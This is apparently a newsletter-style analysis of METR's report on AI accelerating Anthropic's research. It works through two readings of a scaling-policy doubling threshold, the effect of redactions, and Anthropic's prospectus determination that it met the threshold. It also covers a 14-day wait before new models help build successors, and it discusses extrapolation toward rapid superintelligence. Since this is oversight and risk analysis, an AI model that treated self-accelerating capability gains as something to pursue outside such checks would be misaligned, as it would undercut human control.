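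The redactions damage the attribution finding more than the size finding. Outsiders could estimate the company's pace roughly without METR's help. On Epoch's public index, Anthropic's best models gained points from November 2025 to June 2026 at 1.7 times their own earlier rate. Outsiders cannot make a similar estimate for the 80% attribution figure. A court would not accept an expert's percentage without the reasons for it, and the reasons for the 80% are among the redacted material, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

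#### What could make the figure wrong

METR thought it might have overstated the acceleration, because Anthropic's index covers only tasks that are easy to grade. According to Infobae, METR also thought that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But the pace could rise further as Anthropic automates more research tasks.

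METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Its team also disagreed about parts of the evidence.

METR's staff did not expect this result, which counts in the report's favour. thezvi notes that the team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

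### Two readings of the clause

The threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires progress at twice the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions, and at twice its fastest extended rate without them. AI must also plausibly be a substantial cause. Whether METR's figures meet the threshold depends on what "the rate we'd expect" means.

On the overall reading, the expected rate is a continuation of the old trend. Progress has to double, and AI has to be a substantial part of the reason. METR's figure of 1.9 falls just short of doubling, and AI's 80% share clearly meets the second condition.

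On the AI-only reading, the expected rate is what Anthropic would achieve today with the same staff and chips but no AI. If the old pace is 1, progress has increased by 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.72, so the pace without AI would be 1.18. Anthropic would have to reach twice that, or 2.36, and it is well short. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives AI's own effect, about 1.6. (Adding AI's 0.72 to the old pace gives 1.7.)

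The table assumes that AI always accounts for 80% of the increase.

| Overall pace, relative to the earlier rate | Pace without AI | AI's own effect | Overall doubling? | Doubling by AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.06 | 1.2 | No | No |
| 1.9 (METR's index estimate) | 1.18 | 1.6 | Just short | No |
| 2.2 | 1.24 | 1.8 | Yes | No |
| 3.0 (high end of METR's range) | 1.40 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |

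At that share, the overall pace has to reach about 2.67 times the earlier rate before AI alone has doubled it.

The wording supports both readings. "The rate we'd expect" without AI describes a counterfactual, which favours the AI-only reading. But that reading makes the separate requirement that AI be a substantial cause almost redundant, which lawyers try to avoid. The company's practice has varied. In April it asked whether AI had doubled its progress, and in August whether research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. On METR's figures, the answer to the August question would still have been "no" in October.

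Cotra uses the overall reading and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Because 1.9 is below 2, her conclusion depends on rounding, forecasts or the baseline.

Correcting the baseline may bring the 1.9 figure above 2. METR's comparison period ran to October 2025, and Anthropic's engineers were using a good deal of AI by then. Suppose AI had already raised the average pace in that period by 10%. Then the AI-free rate was 1/1.1 of the measured one, and 1.9 becomes 1.9 × 1.1, or 2.09. A contribution of just over 5% would be enough to pass 2. The 10% correction raises AI's own effect only from 1.6 to about 1.8, so the threshold is still not met if only that effect counts. Anthropic could reply that 5% is not a "significant" contribution, in which case the clause permits the uncorrected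 baseline.

Sampling error matters about as much. If METR's interval is read as a probability range with a median of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. That is too low for a regulator who had to prove an overall doubling on the balance of probabilities. It would be hard to deny that a doubling is "plausible", but Anthropic's standard applies that word to the cause of the doubling, not its size. A 40% chance would have justified a halt in the earlier forecasting example, where the threshold was 33%.

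The clause's last condition is easier to meet. It requires that a continued trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. AI's share of the acceleration was growing, and METR saw nothing that would obviously stop that growth.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra also works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Better methods are only one part of progress, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone requires them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it. If labour and chips for experiments matter about equally, the uplift to labour must be the square of that figure, or 4 to 9.

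She then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. She considers this very uncertain but notes that it is close to the staff's figure of 12.

The match is weaker than it looks because it depends on the exponent. An uplift of 12 speeds up progress about 1.6-fold with Anthropic's exponent, but slightly more than doubles it on Cotra's assumptions, so the same poll result could fit either reading of the clause. Cotra's calculation also changes if AI's own effect is 1.6-fold. If methods and compute normally contribute equally, methods would have to improve 2.2 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 5 before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

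Cotra calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The evidence for compounding is much weaker than the evidence for the speedup. A pace that has doubled may not keep rising, and METR's index estimate covers only the year since the bend. thezvi was not surprised by the report but draws a similar extrapolation from it, which he says could fail because of an unexpected bottleneck or a mistaken estimate, among other things.

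### Anthropic's reply and the November determination

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research though it was "hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat prints his defence of the redactions in full. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the danger METR was worried about. He promised a report in the following weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

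The argument is partly persuasive, since a published list of the most productive uses of AI in research would help every competitor. But it is not a reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator or a second evaluator who would keep it confidential.

By then Anthropic had begun to change its position in the prospectus for its planned public share offering. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

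The new version also dropped the statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner, whose newsletter credits a bot as co-author, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

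The card and the filing can both be right, because a ratio averaged over a year lags behind a rising pace. If Anthropic's pace had climbed steadily from 1.6 to 2.2 times the old rate over the year, the average would be 1.9, but the pace would be 2.2 or more when the next model arrived. The clause allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. Without that provision, the company would probably have had to wait several more months for a measured doubling. The phrase "overall rate of progress" also fits the overall reading better than the AI-only one, although Anthropic has not explained which it applied.

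Outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and its redactions to METR's report included forecasts for future models. Still, a company that says it has crossed its own threshold is more believable than one that says it hasn't. But the admission placed little burden on Anthropic, because the policy's consequences are mostly security projects, logging and outside review. Investors may even have welcomed news of faster progress, while hiding a known risk in a prospectus could have exposed the company to lawsuits.

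In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a further restriction, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that the company might lengthen its own. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and assessing whether it can safely monitor major new methods before it adopts them in training.

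A waiting period needs neither a size test nor an attribution test, but its effect depends on how often new models appear. Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training roughly six weeks apart. Suppose each one makes research 1.3 times as fast as the previous one did. With a 14-day wait, staff would lose about three days of work per model. With a 60-day wait, the best model they could use would always be one or two behind the newest, and research would run 23% to 41% slower than with no wait.
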